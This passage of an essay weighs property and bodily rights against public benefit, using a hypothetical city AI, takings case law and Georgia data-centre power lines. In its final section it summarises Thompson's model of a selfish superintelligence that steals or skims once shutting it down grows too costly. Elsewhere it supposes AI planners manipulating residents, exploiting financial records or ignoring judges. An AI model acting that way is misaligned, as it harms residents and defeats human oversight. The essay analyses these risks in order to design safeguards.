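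Eyal's argument depends on attitudes that could change. Harris suggested that "a long period of education or propaganda" might be needed to overcome our horror of his lottery. A persuasive AI could probably shorten that period, so it shouldn't be allowed to change how residents feel about their bodies and then cite their new feelings as a reason to take blood. As long as people keep their current attitudes, Eyal has identified a real harm that doesn't appear in a donor's medical results.

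### One sample, a year of donations, or surgery

The burden on the resident depends on how the city makes the treatment. It might need a single tube of blood, from which a laboratory could copy the antibody, or weekly donations for a year, or an operation to remove marrow. If the wrong lies in using her as a resource, forcing any of these on her would be wrong, although taking the tube of blood would be a much smaller wrong than the operation.

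Brennan's balancing test separates them more clearly. Taking the tube of blood is physically like the test in *Schmerber*, but that case doesn't authorize the city to test someone it doesn't suspect of a crime. Surgery under a general anaesthetic would be at least as intrusive as the operation the Court refused to allow in Lee's case. The weekly donations are harder to classify. Each visit would be minor, but 52 of them would limit where she could travel and what work she could do, which would make the year more like a military draft than a blood test. The city should judge that burden as a whole, as it should with hundreds of small rules about one house.

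Whether the body replaces what is taken is a poorer guide, because marrow usually grows back but the operation would still be far worse than the tube. Fabre's argument would probably support taking the tube, and might support the weekly donations if the resident could still lead a decent life. It could even support the operation if the risk were low enough and other people's lives depended on it.

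The city would also have to show that it needed her. Virginia already had good evidence against Lee, and the city may likewise have other ways to get the antibody. It could offer free tests to volunteers, who might include another carrier, or have its AI design a substitute. If those efforts failed, the best policy would probably be to rule out force for all three procedures, leaving aside a catastrophe, and to base how hard the city may press her to agree on how intrusive each procedure is.

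### Pressure without force

Jacobson could avoid vaccination by paying $5. The city might set a similar fine for refusing to give the tube of blood, but because the resident isn't a danger to anyone, it would have to rely on Fabre's argument that other people's need gives them a claim. Fabre proposes a year of compulsory civilian service, with only a fine for those who don't enrol. Gheaus points out that this would let people buy their way out. Almost anyone could refuse on principle if the fine were $50, but raising it to $50,000 wouldn't solve the problem, because then only the rich could refuse.

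The city could also threaten to withhold services. Jacobson's lawyers counted 13 states that kept unvaccinated children out of public schools. That rule was at least connected to a danger, since those children might infect their classmates. A city that refused the resident flood insurance until she gave blood would fail something like the *Nollan* test for permit conditions, because her antibodies have nothing to do with her flood risk.

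It may seem fairer to deny her the treatment she refused to help make. Singer suggested a voluntary version of the lottery, in which only members would share the risks and benefits. A city could set up a similar scheme for antibodies, and people who joined before anyone knew whose blood would be useful would have little reason to complain about being asked. But if the city had the only treatment for a deadly disease, people would have little choice but to join.

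Offering money is usually less troubling, because she can refuse and be no worse off. Many people would happily give a tube of blood for $1 million. The same offer for a risky operation is more worrying if she accepts it because she is about to lose her home, and worse still if the city's own building ban made her poor. As with the 40 houses, an AI with access to her financial records could use them to offer her less. To prevent that, the city could set the payment in advance based on the time, pain and risk, and deny the system that makes the offer access to those records.

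Appeals to conscience can also become a kind of pressure. Shimp won his case, but the judge condemned him in a published opinion. An AI could send the resident a message every morning about a different sick child, or tell her neighbours that she was holding up the treatment. The city should make its request once, answer her questions and keep her name private. If she agrees to weekly donations, she must be free to stop, so the city would need a reserve of the treatment before patients came to depend on her.

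## Can a large enough benefit override one person's claim?

Suppose that no volunteer or laboratory can supply the antibody, that people will die unless surgeons take marrow from the resident who has it, and that she has refused. A collective optimizer would probably operate to save even one patient. Many people would agree with the judge in *McFall* that saving one patient doesn't entitle the city to operate on her by force, but they might be less sure if a thousand patients needed her marrow, or a million.

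### A total, a constraint or a threshold

Choosing the best total is attractive because it ignores nobody. The patients' lives matter as much as the resident's, and they did nothing to deserve the disease. The usual reply is that operating on her would do harm, while leaving them untreated would only allow it. Carlsmith's essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that this distinction doesn't matter in the right way to the people who stand to be harmed, since a patient loses his life whether somebody kills him or lets him die.

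Someone who cares only about total benefit can still support a firm rule against forced surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes theories that use consequences to choose rules and the rules to judge acts. Officials who make exceptions are often biased or mistaken, so a rule without exceptions may produce better results. But Carlsmith points out that following a rule for this reason means trusting something you haven't fully calculated. A more capable AI planner would miscalculate less often and have less reason to trust the rule, so the rule would give the resident less protection.

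Nozick defended a very different view in chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal but aren't part of the goal. This matters when violating one right would prevent several other violations. Nozick imagined someone who could calm a murderous mob by punishing a person he knew to be innocent. The goal of minimising rights violations would require the punishment, but a side constraint forbids it, even if the mob then violates many more people's rights.

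Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. You might accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because you get the benefit yourself. When a city makes the resident suffer to save other people, there is no larger person who both suffers and benefits.

Critics find it paradoxical to think violations are terrible yet refuse to commit one to prevent five. A defender can answer that a right is a limit on how people may act, not a good to be maximized. On this view, the surgeon must respect the woman's right however many patients are waiting, because her body doesn't belong to them. The reply is reasonable, but it gets harder to accept as the number of patients grows. Nozick himself hoped largely to avoid the question of whether constraints still hold when breaking one would avert "catastrophic moral horror".

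Cook, in a thesis on the subject, notes that some philosophers would accept a catastrophe rather than violate one person's rights. Others adopt threshold deontology, the view that rights hold against ordinary gains but give way when enough is at stake. Its best-known defender is the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who thought it wrong to torture one innocent person to save two others from torture, but not to save a city. The threshold can also depend on how serious the wrong is, so a much smaller benefit might justify taking a tube of blood by force than would justify forced surgery.

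Larry Alexander, a law professor, objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If it takes 1,000 lives to justify the operation, why not 900 or 2,000? Moore compared this to asking how many stones make a heap, since heaps exist even though we can't name the number. His later paper, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), responds to Alexander's further charge that thresholds are foreign to the theory they are meant to save. That charge seems too strong. If good consequences always count for something and a right normally outweighs them, it is no surprise that enough of them could outweigh the right.

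Alexander's more troubling objection is that, near the threshold, endangering one more person can save everyone. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 patients need the marrow. The city may not operate, but if one more person catches the disease, it may, and everybody lives. The city would therefore have a reason to infect a healthy volunteer, who would be cured with the rest. If there were 1,000 patients and a doctor cured one of them in some other way, the city could no longer operate and the other 999 would die. Moore's comparison with a heap doesn't answer this objection, because even if the threshold is blurred, each extra person in danger improves the others' chances.

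### A man trapped in a television station

All of this assumes that the people on the other side stand to lose their lives. But a trivial benefit can also look decisive when enough people receive it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, trapped under fallen equipment in a television station's transmitter room and receiving extremely painful electric shocks from it. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

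If we add up the losses, enough viewers must outweigh him. Suppose his 15 minutes are a million times as bad as one viewer's annoyance. With two million viewers, the total favours leaving him there. Hart points out that adding up losses has this result even if each small loss is a fleeting itch.

Refusing to add claims at all seems equally wrong, since it would mean saving one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis. Limited aggregation is the view that claims add up only when they are close enough in size. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version on which we should save many people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, but should never let someone die to prevent very minor harms, however many people would suffer them.

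Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out Voorhoeve's test. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A person's claim is stronger the more good the help would do her and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The test then requires choosing the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

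Voorhoeve's rationale is based on how far people may put their own interests first. You may keep the use of your legs even if giving it up would save a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. So when choosing between strangers, preventing one person's paralysis can be weighed against saving another's life, but preventing a headache can't.

Under the flood plan, the widow would lose her home of fifty years. If the embankment's only benefit were saving 200,000 households $20 a year each on insurance, the total of $4 million a year would not count under the test, because none of those households has a claim nearly as strong as hers. If the embankment instead kept 500 other families from losing their homes, their claims would be relevant and would together outweigh hers.

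Voorhoeve's test concerns whom to help, but the city would be harming the homeowner. If small savings couldn't justify leaving her house to burn, they surely can't justify demolishing it. Although 500 families have the stronger claim to help, that alone doesn't show that the city may take her house to help them, and a believer in side constraints would still say it may not.

The test could also rule out ordinary public works, since a road may only save 100,000 commuters five minutes a day. Compensation could allow many such projects to pass. An owner who gets a similar house nearby and a generous payment may lose only a few weeks to the move, and years of shorter journeys might be relevant to a loss that small. No payment would make the widow's loss small, so the road would have to go round her home.

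Tomlin and others have criticised the test because its verdict can depend on how we group the choices. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least 5% as strong as the strongest claim against it. A city clinic can spare 30 people a bad cold, with claims of strength 1 each, or one person a broken leg, with a claim of 20. Each cold is just strong enough to be relevant, so the test favours preventing the colds, by 30 to 20. In a separate choice, the clinic can save one of two people, whose claims are 100 and 95, and it saves the first.

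Now suppose it must choose between two packages. One contains both winners, the 30 colds and the claim of 100. The other contains both losers, the broken leg and the claim of 95. Each cold is now less than 5% as strong as the strongest claim against it, the claim of 95, so the colds no longer count. The broken leg still does, so the second package wins by 115 to 100, although nobody's claim has changed.

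This is one half of a dilemma that the philosopher Joe Horton presents. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* replies that views of this kind can't avoid such reversals, but that the reversals aren't devastating. That may be right for a person who faces one choice at a time, but an AI planner decides thousands of things and could choose how to group them. It might be able to get a different answer just by putting two decisions in the same plan, so somebody else should fix the grouping in advance.

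### When the stakes are vast

The relevance test offers no protection when the AI promises an enormous number of whole lives. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that threshold deontology has the same problem as utilitarianism. If you may violate a right only to save x lives, a powerful enough agent will soon find something worth more than x lives.

Suppose forced surgery is permitted once it would save a million lives, a threshold a city official is unlikely ever to reach. Carlsmith cites Toby Ord's estimate that a civilisation could reach roughly 20 billion galaxies. Even if each held only one happy person, someone who counts creating a life as equal to saving one would value settling them at 20,000 times the threshold. If an AI thought the resident's marrow would help bring this about, the threshold would permit it to operate on her and 19,999 other people.

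If the AI multiplies the size of a gain by its probability, as most theories of rational choice recommend, even a tiny chance of an enormous gain can pass the threshold.

| What the plan might achieve | Probability at which the expected gain reaches a million lives |
|---|---|
| Saving 10 million people | 1 in 10 |
| Saving all 8 billion people alive | 1 in 8,000 |
| One new life in each of 20 billion galaxies | 1 in 20,000 |
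| A billion new lives in each of those galaxies | 1 in 20 trillion |

At 1 in 20 trillion, nearly any plan might qualify. The AI could reason that clearing the widow's house a month early would free some engineers to speed up other work, which would very slightly improve the odds of settling space. Nobody could test such a claim. A threshold meant to allow exceptions in a catastrophe would then leave the resident no safer than if the AI had maximised the total from the start.

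### Repairing the threshold

One fix is to raise the threshold as the stakes grow. The city might require a plan to save at least 1% of all the lives the planner's choices could affect. With 8 billion people, that is 80 million lives. But if people might one day fill 20 billion galaxies with a billion inhabitants each, 1% is 2 × 10^17 lives, and the AI couldn't take a tube of blood by force to save everyone now alive. Much would also depend on who decided which lives to include. The family in *Murr* lost partly because the court counted their two lots as one property, and a planner could similarly raise or lower this threshold by changing which lives it counted.

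Another rule would count only averted disasters. Preventing an epidemic would count, but creating happy people wouldn't. This fits the common view that nobody has a complaint if we fail to bring them into existence. But an AI could describe an unsettled galaxy as a disaster for the billion people who would have lived there. Justice Scalia made a similar point in *Lucas* about laws justified as preventing harm. To exclude such cases, the rule would have to count only disasters for people who already exist or will exist whatever the AI does. Even then, as the table shows, a 1-in-8,000 chance of saving everyone alive would be enough to override one person's claim.

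The AI could also ignore gains that are too speculative, say those with a probability below 1 in 100. The drawback is that small dangers add up. If a society faces 1,000 independent threats, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will happen, and a planner that dismissed each threat separately would overlook that risk. Sensible precautions, such as stockpiling medicine, rarely require violating anybody's rights, so the cut-off could apply only to plans that do.

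Any cut-off needs an accurate probability. Suppose an AI reviews a million situations a year, and forced surgery is the only way to prevent a catastrophe in one of them. If the AI recognises that one but raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 others, it will recommend about 100 unnecessary operations. Its recommendations would be right about 1% of the time, even if it reported near certainty every time. The cut-off should therefore use the AI's record in similar cases rather than its stated confidence, though that record will be short because real catastrophes are rare.

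Having no threshold is the simplest fix and the hardest to exploit. An AI that could never operate on anyone by force would gain nothing from inventing a catastrophe. But if a million people would certainly die without one tube of the resident's blood, very few of us would think the resident's refusal should be final.

The most promising combination is probably to count only people who exist or will exist anyway, and to require that the danger be both likely and close. A distant danger leaves time to look for a volunteer or design a substitute. This would exclude the galaxies but allow an exception in a deadly epidemic. It wouldn't answer Alexander, because somebody would still have to choose a number, and patients just short of it would die.

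### Fires, storms and cedar trees

The law of emergencies has mostly dealt with close, visible dangers like this. It also separates the question of whether someone may destroy another person's property from the question of whether he must then pay for it, while a single threshold combines the two.

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1910), a ship had finished unloading when a violent storm made it too dangerous to leave the dock. The crew replaced the ropes as they frayed, and the waves drove the ship against the dock repeatedly. The court agreed that keeping the ship there was prudent, but it still made the shipowner pay for the damage because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

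The law has often treated governments more leniently. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Virginia law that required owners to cut down red cedars infected with cedar rust, a fungus that damages apple trees, if the cedars endangered an orchard within two miles. An owner could ask a court to review the order and could keep the wood, but the state paid nothing for the value of the standing trees. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone reasoned that letting the disease ruin the orchards would have been "none the less a choice", so the state could destroy one kind of property to save another that the legislature considered more valuable to the public.

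Stone's argument treats allowing harm as equivalent to causing it, and then compares the value of the two sides. Read broadly, it would justify maximising total value, but the decision concerned ornamental trees, and nothing in it suggests that Virginia could have injured the cedars' owners for the same purpose. Fischel (2004) finds that people commonly accepted that the side with the higher commercial value should prevail in such disputes. He attributes the lack of compensation to moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will cover their losses. If the state had paid the full value of every infected cedar, owners would have had less reason to remove the trees themselves.

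During the Second World War, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the U.S. Army destroyed oil companies' terminals so that the enemy couldn't use them. The government later paid for the oil but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause didn't require the government to pay for the terminals. Two dissenters thought the public should pay for property that the army had destroyed for the common good.

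### Vicki Baker's house

In July 2020, an armed fugitive who had kidnapped a 15-year-old girl hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He released the girl but told police he planned to shoot it out with them. Officers fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the front and garage doors, and flattened the fence with a tank-like vehicle. They found that he had killed himself. The damage came to about $50,000, and the explosions left Baker's dog blind and deaf. Her insurer refused to pay, as insurers usually do when the government causes the damage, and the city refused too.

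Everyone agreed that the police had acted properly. A jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000, but a federal appeals court reversed the award. The court held that the Takings Clause requires no compensation when officers need to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal. In a statement on *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024), Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, took no position on who should have won but called the question serious. If the city had demolished the house to build a park, it would have owed Baker compensation. It instead damaged the house for a different public benefit, and she alone had to bear the cost. Sotomayor quoted the *Armstrong* principle on this point.

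She also distinguished necessary destruction from inevitable destruction. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), firefighters destroyed a building to stop a fire from spreading. She treated that loss, like the one in *Caltex*, as inevitable. But Baker's house would have survived if the fugitive had surrendered or the police had waited him out. The table applies her distinction to all five cases. Its middle column is partly an inference from the facts.

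| What somebody destroyed or damaged | Would the owner probably have lost it anyway? | Did the owner have to bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bowditch*: a building in the path of a fire | Yes | Yes |
| *Miller*: cedars near orchards | No | Yes, apart from the wood |
| *Vincent*: a dock in a storm | No | No, the shipowner paid |
| *Caltex*: oil terminals near an invading army | Yes, at least during the war | Yes |
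| *Baker*: a house with a fugitive inside | No | Yes, under the appeals court's ruling |

Each act was allowed, so something else must explain the decisions about payment. Inevitability explains *Bowditch* and *Caltex* fairly well, because a building that will burn within the hour is worth very little to its owner. It doesn't explain *Miller* or the ruling against Baker. In *Vincent*, the party that gained from the damage had to pay for it, and under the reasoning in *Armstrong*, the public should do the same.

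The law remains unsettled. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear two similar cases on October 19, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) describes both. In Los Angeles, a police team wrecked Carlos Pena's print shop while pursuing a fugitive barricaded inside, and Pena put his losses at about $60,000. Pena accepted that the officers had acted lawfully and reasonably, Bennett wrote in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* for the appeals court, which ruled against Pena. In South Bend, Indiana, police fired 30 tear gas canisters into Amy Hadley's home while looking for a man who had never been there, because they had wrongly connected him to her internet address.

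Hadley lost under a broader rule than Pena did. The appeals court in her case requires no compensation for any damage that police do under the police power, so she couldn't recover even though the search was a mistake. The same court used the police power to uphold a Chicago scheme that lets the city take a car over unpaid parking tickets and keep the proceeds. The city sold one man's car as scrap for $273 without reducing what he owed. Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, wrote that she had "serious concerns" about that ruling, but thought lower courts should consider the issue further.

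*Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026), a study by the Institute for Justice, the firm that represented Pena, finds that governments often deny compensation for police damage that they could easily afford. One objection to paying is that officers might hesitate in an emergency. Paying from a general fund could reduce that risk, because the officers who fired the tear gas wouldn't have to pay for the damage themselves.

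A duty to pay makes an emergency exception less dangerous, but it matters most once the act itself is justified. It can't set the threshold for the exception, because an AI that expected to create a billion lives in every galaxy would pay the resident any sum for her marrow. Nozick's doubts about compensation also apply even more strongly to surgery.

Suppose that during a storm the city's AI opens a gate to lower the river, which saves thousands of people but destroys houses worth $3 million. If the gate had stayed closed, there was still an 80% chance that the river would have destroyed those houses by morning. The owners therefore lost a 20% chance of keeping their homes, and that chance was worth $600,000 in total. The city should pay them at least that much, rather than paying nothing because the loss was likely. An AI designed to save the city money would have a reason to put the chance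 of destruction at 99%, so someone else should calculate it from river readings taken before the gate opened.

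## Who may hold the power to take?

If one AI opened the floodgate, valued the lost houses and ruled on the owners' complaints, it would hold more power than American law gives to anyone who takes property. Cities, railways and electricity companies have the power of eminent domain only because a legislature gave it to them, and the legislature can attach conditions or take it back. An owner can also put her case to people who don't work for the taker.

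### From the grant to the lawsuit

The legislature must grant the power to take, so that takers cannot appoint themselves. Texas grants eminent domain to pipeline companies that carry other companies' products as well as their own. A company called Denbury Green qualified by ticking a box on a one-page state form. In *Texas Rice Land Partners v. Denbury Green Pipeline-Texas* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court held that a landowner could dispute the company's claim and make it prove that it would serve other customers. The landowner lost five years later, when the court reviewed the evidence, rather than taking the company's word, and decided that Denbury had proved it.

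An owner who never hears about a taking can't contest it, so the taker must also give notice. New York City once took the right to divert a river that ran past a summer house and announced the plan in newspapers and on posters along the river. In *Schroeder v. City of New York* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough, because the city could easily have found the owner's name in public records and sent a letter.

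The taker then makes an offer, which may make force unnecessary. For projects that use federal money, a 1970 statute directs agencies to appraise a property before negotiating and to offer at least the appraised value. This discourages them from making low opening offers to owners who are frightened or badly advised, although owners can't sue to enforce the statute's directions.

A hearing lets the owner correct the taker's mistakes, but it is little use after construction has started. Landowners in the path of an interstate gas pipeline must ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves such pipelines, to reconsider its approval before they can go to court. For years, the commission routinely gave itself unlimited time to answer, while companies condemned land and started building. A federal appeals court ended the practice in *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC* (2020).

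Whoever hears the objection should also have no stake in the outcome. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), an Ohio mayor judged traffic cases in a village that got much of its income from fines. He kept none of the money, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that his responsibility for the village's finances disqualified him. It added that a later appeal to a neutral judge wouldn't fix the problem. A city AI that both managed the flood budget and heard the owners' objections would be in much the same position as the mayor.

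Whoever takes property shouldn't also set the price. Congress once authorised the taking of a company's lock and dam on the Monongahela River and ordered that the valuation leave out the company's right to charge tolls. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could choose what to take, but that the courts had to decide what it owed.

Finally, an owner can sue a government that has taken property without admitting it. Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres in Pennsylvania, and her township ordered anyone with a cemetery on their land to let the public in during the day. An official said there were old graves on hers. Under a 1985 precedent, she had to seek compensation in state court before she could bring a federal claim, and a later decision meant that losing in state court would usually end the federal claim too. In *Knick v. Township of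 Scott* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the 1985 precedent, five to four, and let owners go straight to federal court. But it also said that courts needn't stop a taking as long as the owner has a way to get paid afterwards, so a lawsuit of this kind normally gets the owner money, and she may still lose her property.

Under these safeguards, an owner can rarely argue that another route would have been better. Courts mostly leave the choice of route to the taker, as they leave the choice of purpose to officials after *Kelo*.

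### A company with the power of a government

Private companies that hold the power to take land test its safeguards hardest, because they answer to shareholders. Congress lets any company with a federal certificate for a gas pipeline condemn the land it needs. PennEast obtained a certificate for a 116-mile pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, then went to court to take 42 parcels in which New Jersey had an interest. The state held most of these interests to protect the land from development. It argued that a private company can't sue a state without the state's consent.

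In *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for the company. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the states had accepted federal eminent domain when they joined the Union, and that Congress could pass this power on to a private company, as it had done in various forms since the country's early years. Justice Barrett dissented, arguing that Congress's authority over commerce didn't allow it to strip a state of its immunity from private lawsuits.

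A delegated power can therefore be strong enough to use against a state. But PennEast abandoned its pipeline a few months after winning, because it hadn't obtained all the permits it needed from New Jersey. Several authorities could each have stopped the project, and the certificate removed only some of those obstacles.

### Power lines for data centres

Electricity companies also hold the power, and the growth of AI has led them to seek more land. Georgia Power is planning a 35-mile, 500-kilovolt line through four counties southwest of Atlanta. The line will affect more than 330 private properties and 21 homes, according to WSB-TV's *New Georgia Power lines could affect hundreds of properties*. Hong (2026), in *‘My childhood home is being taken’*, puts the number of homes at nearly 30. The company expects to start clearing land in early 2027 and finish the line in 2028, according to its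 project page, *Ashley Park*.

Rachael Maszk and her husband bought two acres because of the woods behind the house. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026) reports that a company wants an easement (a right to use someone else's land) over about a third of the property. The couple would rather sell the whole property. Maszk estimated that she spent at least two hours a day for several weeks on calls and emails.

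Another owner, Cynthia Van Epps, expects the new wires to pass about 12 feet from her bedroom window. "This house wasn't for sale," she says in The Macon Melody's *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines*. She calls herself a holdout and wants a comparable home nearby, but she can't find one for the amount offered. A company spokesperson said its first offer is "125% over fair market value", while Van Epps calls the offer a "lowball". For a $400,000 house, 125% over market value would be $900,000, but the spokesperson may have meant 125% of market value, which would be $500,000.

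The company replies that it has a duty to serve all its customers and that it uses eminent domain only as a last resort, in fewer than 1% of its land deals. It did so five times in the past year and never for a home, according to Fortune (2026). It also plans to widen an existing corridor, which probably disturbs fewer people than a new one would.

Like the embankment, the project probably needs some compulsion. Even if each of 330 owners independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only about 4%. But the low rate of condemnation doesn't show that the other owners were willing, because they knew their property could be condemned if they refused. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* reports that some homeowners see the choice as selling or having the state take the house.

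The two sides also disagree about who the line is for. The company estimates that 70 to 80% of the power will help serve data centres, CBS News reports. The project page says that the line isn't for a specific customer. Both can be true, because data centres could use most of the power without any one of them using most of it. Bob Sherrier, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, points out that the company's 2022 plan had about 50 miles of new high-voltage routes over ten years, and the plan now has more than 1,000 miles of new lines. He attributes the change to data centres.

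Some of the need for new power infrastructure may come from data centre companies' own choices. QTS is building a huge campus in Fayetteville, and a county official told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the site needed extra power infrastructure because QTS chose a different electricity supplier from the one the county had expected. Prologis says it put its planned campus next to existing infrastructure to avoid new lines across the county. Merrill wanted courts to look harder at a taking when the government had caused its own difficulty. A regulator could likewise look harder at a taking when the customer's choices had created the need for it.

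Georgia law makes this kind of scrutiny unlikely. After *Kelo*, the state passed a statute that excludes economic development from the definition of public use but includes public utilities. Georgia Power probably couldn't condemn a farm just because a data centre there would bring jobs, but it can condemn the same farm for a power line that mostly serves data centres. Sherrier thinks everything the company is doing is legal. In Route Fifty's *Outrage over surge of data centers in Georgia* (2026), a critic named Sharma asks who decides whether a line is for a data centre or for "grid strengthening". If the company decides, its position is much like Denbury's when it ticked the box.

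Reform has been slow. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact* (2026) reports that Georgia lawmakers ended their 2026 session without passing any of the protections consumer advocates wanted. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas* reports that the state's utility commission will soon have its first Democratic majority in 30 years. That could bring tougher rules for big power users, but experts in Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* expect legal limits and slow planning to weaken the effect at first. The legislature returns in January 2027, about when the company plans to start clearing land.

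Notice has also been uneven. Georgia Power (2025) wrote to residents along the 35-mile line early in the project. Along another planned line, which would cross Toombs County, many owners had heard from the company but had not received a complete map, according to The Advance News, so they could not suggest a better route.

Ohio may make condemnation easier. In November, *Leaked bill could allow Ohio data centers to seize land* (Trau, 2026) revealed a draft bill that would widen the state's definition of a public utility. *Farmers gear up for war over leaked bill* (Raw Story, 2026) explains that the definition would cover developers that hold a state certificate for a transmission line or gas pipeline, and legal experts think such a developer could seize land to power or even host a data centre. Bill Reineke, the incoming state Senate president, is working on the bill and says it wouldn't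 give eminent domain to anyone who lacks it today.

The draft would also let these companies use "quick take", in which a company deposits money and takes the property before the final price is settled. An independent court would still set that price, but the Ohio Farm Bureau objects that the company would have the land before a court had determined the owner's rights.

### When the planner is also the judge

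Suppose the city lets its AI choose the embankment's route, value the 40 houses and rule on the owners' objections. The case for this starts with how badly people have done these jobs. New York's appraisals were often far from market value, poor owners in Chicago did worse than rich ones, and the officials who took Bruce's Beach used a lawful power. An AI might have no election to win and no friends in the property business. It could give a $100,000 house as much attention as a $1 million one, and it could answer Maszk's questions in minutes.

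If the AI is much more accurate than human judges, their review could make decisions worse. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 takings, of which 980 are justified and 20 are not. If a judge rejects 12 of the 20 but also rejects 10% of the justified ones, she corrects 12 mistakes and makes 98 new ones.

But the mistakes may not be equally serious. If each wrongful taking does $400,000 of harm, the judge prevents $4.8 million of harm in total. If each wrongful rejection only sends the plan back for a month, at a cost of $20,000, her wrongful rejections cost about $2 million. Review is worthwhile in this example as long as each wrongful rejection costs less than about $49,000. In an emergency, a wrongful rejection could cost far more, and it may be better to let the AI act first and review its actions afterwards.

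The larger difficulty is confirming that only 20 of the takings were wrong. An AI that decides all the objections also produces the record of its own mistakes. If it misjudges how much people care about their homes, it will probably misjudge their complaints in the same way, and its record will show few mistakes. Someone else has to examine at least a sample of the cases before anyone can trust the figure.

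Even an AI that is honest and right on average will tend to undervalue what it takes. Suppose it compares 1,000 routes that would each really cost the owners $12 million, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of $1 million. It picks the route with the lowest estimate, which will typically be about $8.8 million. A careful designer could correct for this bias, but a separate appraiser who looked only at the chosen route wouldn't have it, and the owners wouldn't have to trust the designer's correction.

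The owners would get a more independent second appraisal from another developer's system, chosen by a court rather than the city, because a second copy of the same AI would probably share the first one's errors. It may be most sensible to let AI do most of the appraising and explaining, and to keep the final decision with people who can refuse. Their refusal also has to take effect, so the AI must not be able to ignore a judge's orders.

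### Trade or theft

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what would happen if people gradually lost the power to stop an AI. His artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, does not care about people's welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it.

At first, a government can still punish an AI for stealing, but it will do so only if the theft would cost people more than the punishment would. Suppose a theft would cost them $10 million. If cutting off the AI's electricity would cost $6 million, the AI expects the government to do it, so it trades instead of stealing. If cutting off the electricity would cost $15 million, the AI expects the government to put up with the theft, so it steals. A city that relies on its AI to run the pumps and the hospitals should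 worry about this, because the more it depends on the system, the more a shutdown costs.

Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move much of their production to a rival's territory and never return. It can instead "skim" a smaller amount every year. Let S be the gain from taking everything once, T the yearly gain from skimming, and s what the AI can still get each year after people flee. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI skims if

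δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, this becomes 8δ ≥ 4. The AI skims as long as it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's.

People may also be trapped, because one AI dominates or several collude. The same inequality then applies for a different reason. People who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more, so later thefts bring in less even though nobody has moved. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson thinks such an AI would probably be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. It might promise a cap on its share or "due process before taking", if people would then produce enough extra to make the promise worth keeping.

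In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. The AI must then pay in advance to get more.

| Situation | What people can do | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment is affordable | Punish theft | Trades | Trades |
| Too strong to punish, but has rivals | Leave | Takes part of what they make | Takes everything, and people flee |
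| Too strong to punish, and people are trapped | Nothing | Takes part of what they make | Takes everything |
| One chance to take | Produce no surplus | Pays in advance | Ignores them |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful, selfish AI must destroy everyone, but people have much less protection in the model than under the Takings Clause. In the two middle cases, even a patient AI never pays for what it takes. Thompson accepts that the same logic describes a rational slave-owner.

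The protection also depends on the AI wanting things that people haven't made yet, but land already exists. In the example above, if the AI could still get 5 a year after taking everything, it would need a δ of at least 0.8 to hold back. If it could get 6, no amount of patience would be enough, and an AI with its own mining robots might get more than that. Thompson answers that even an AI that is better at everything would leave people some of the work, because it has more valuable uses for its own computing power. Even if so, their work might be worth less to the AI than the land and energy they need to live. Leaving also doesn't help someone whose main possession is a house, since she can't take the land with her.

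### Would anyone's property survive?

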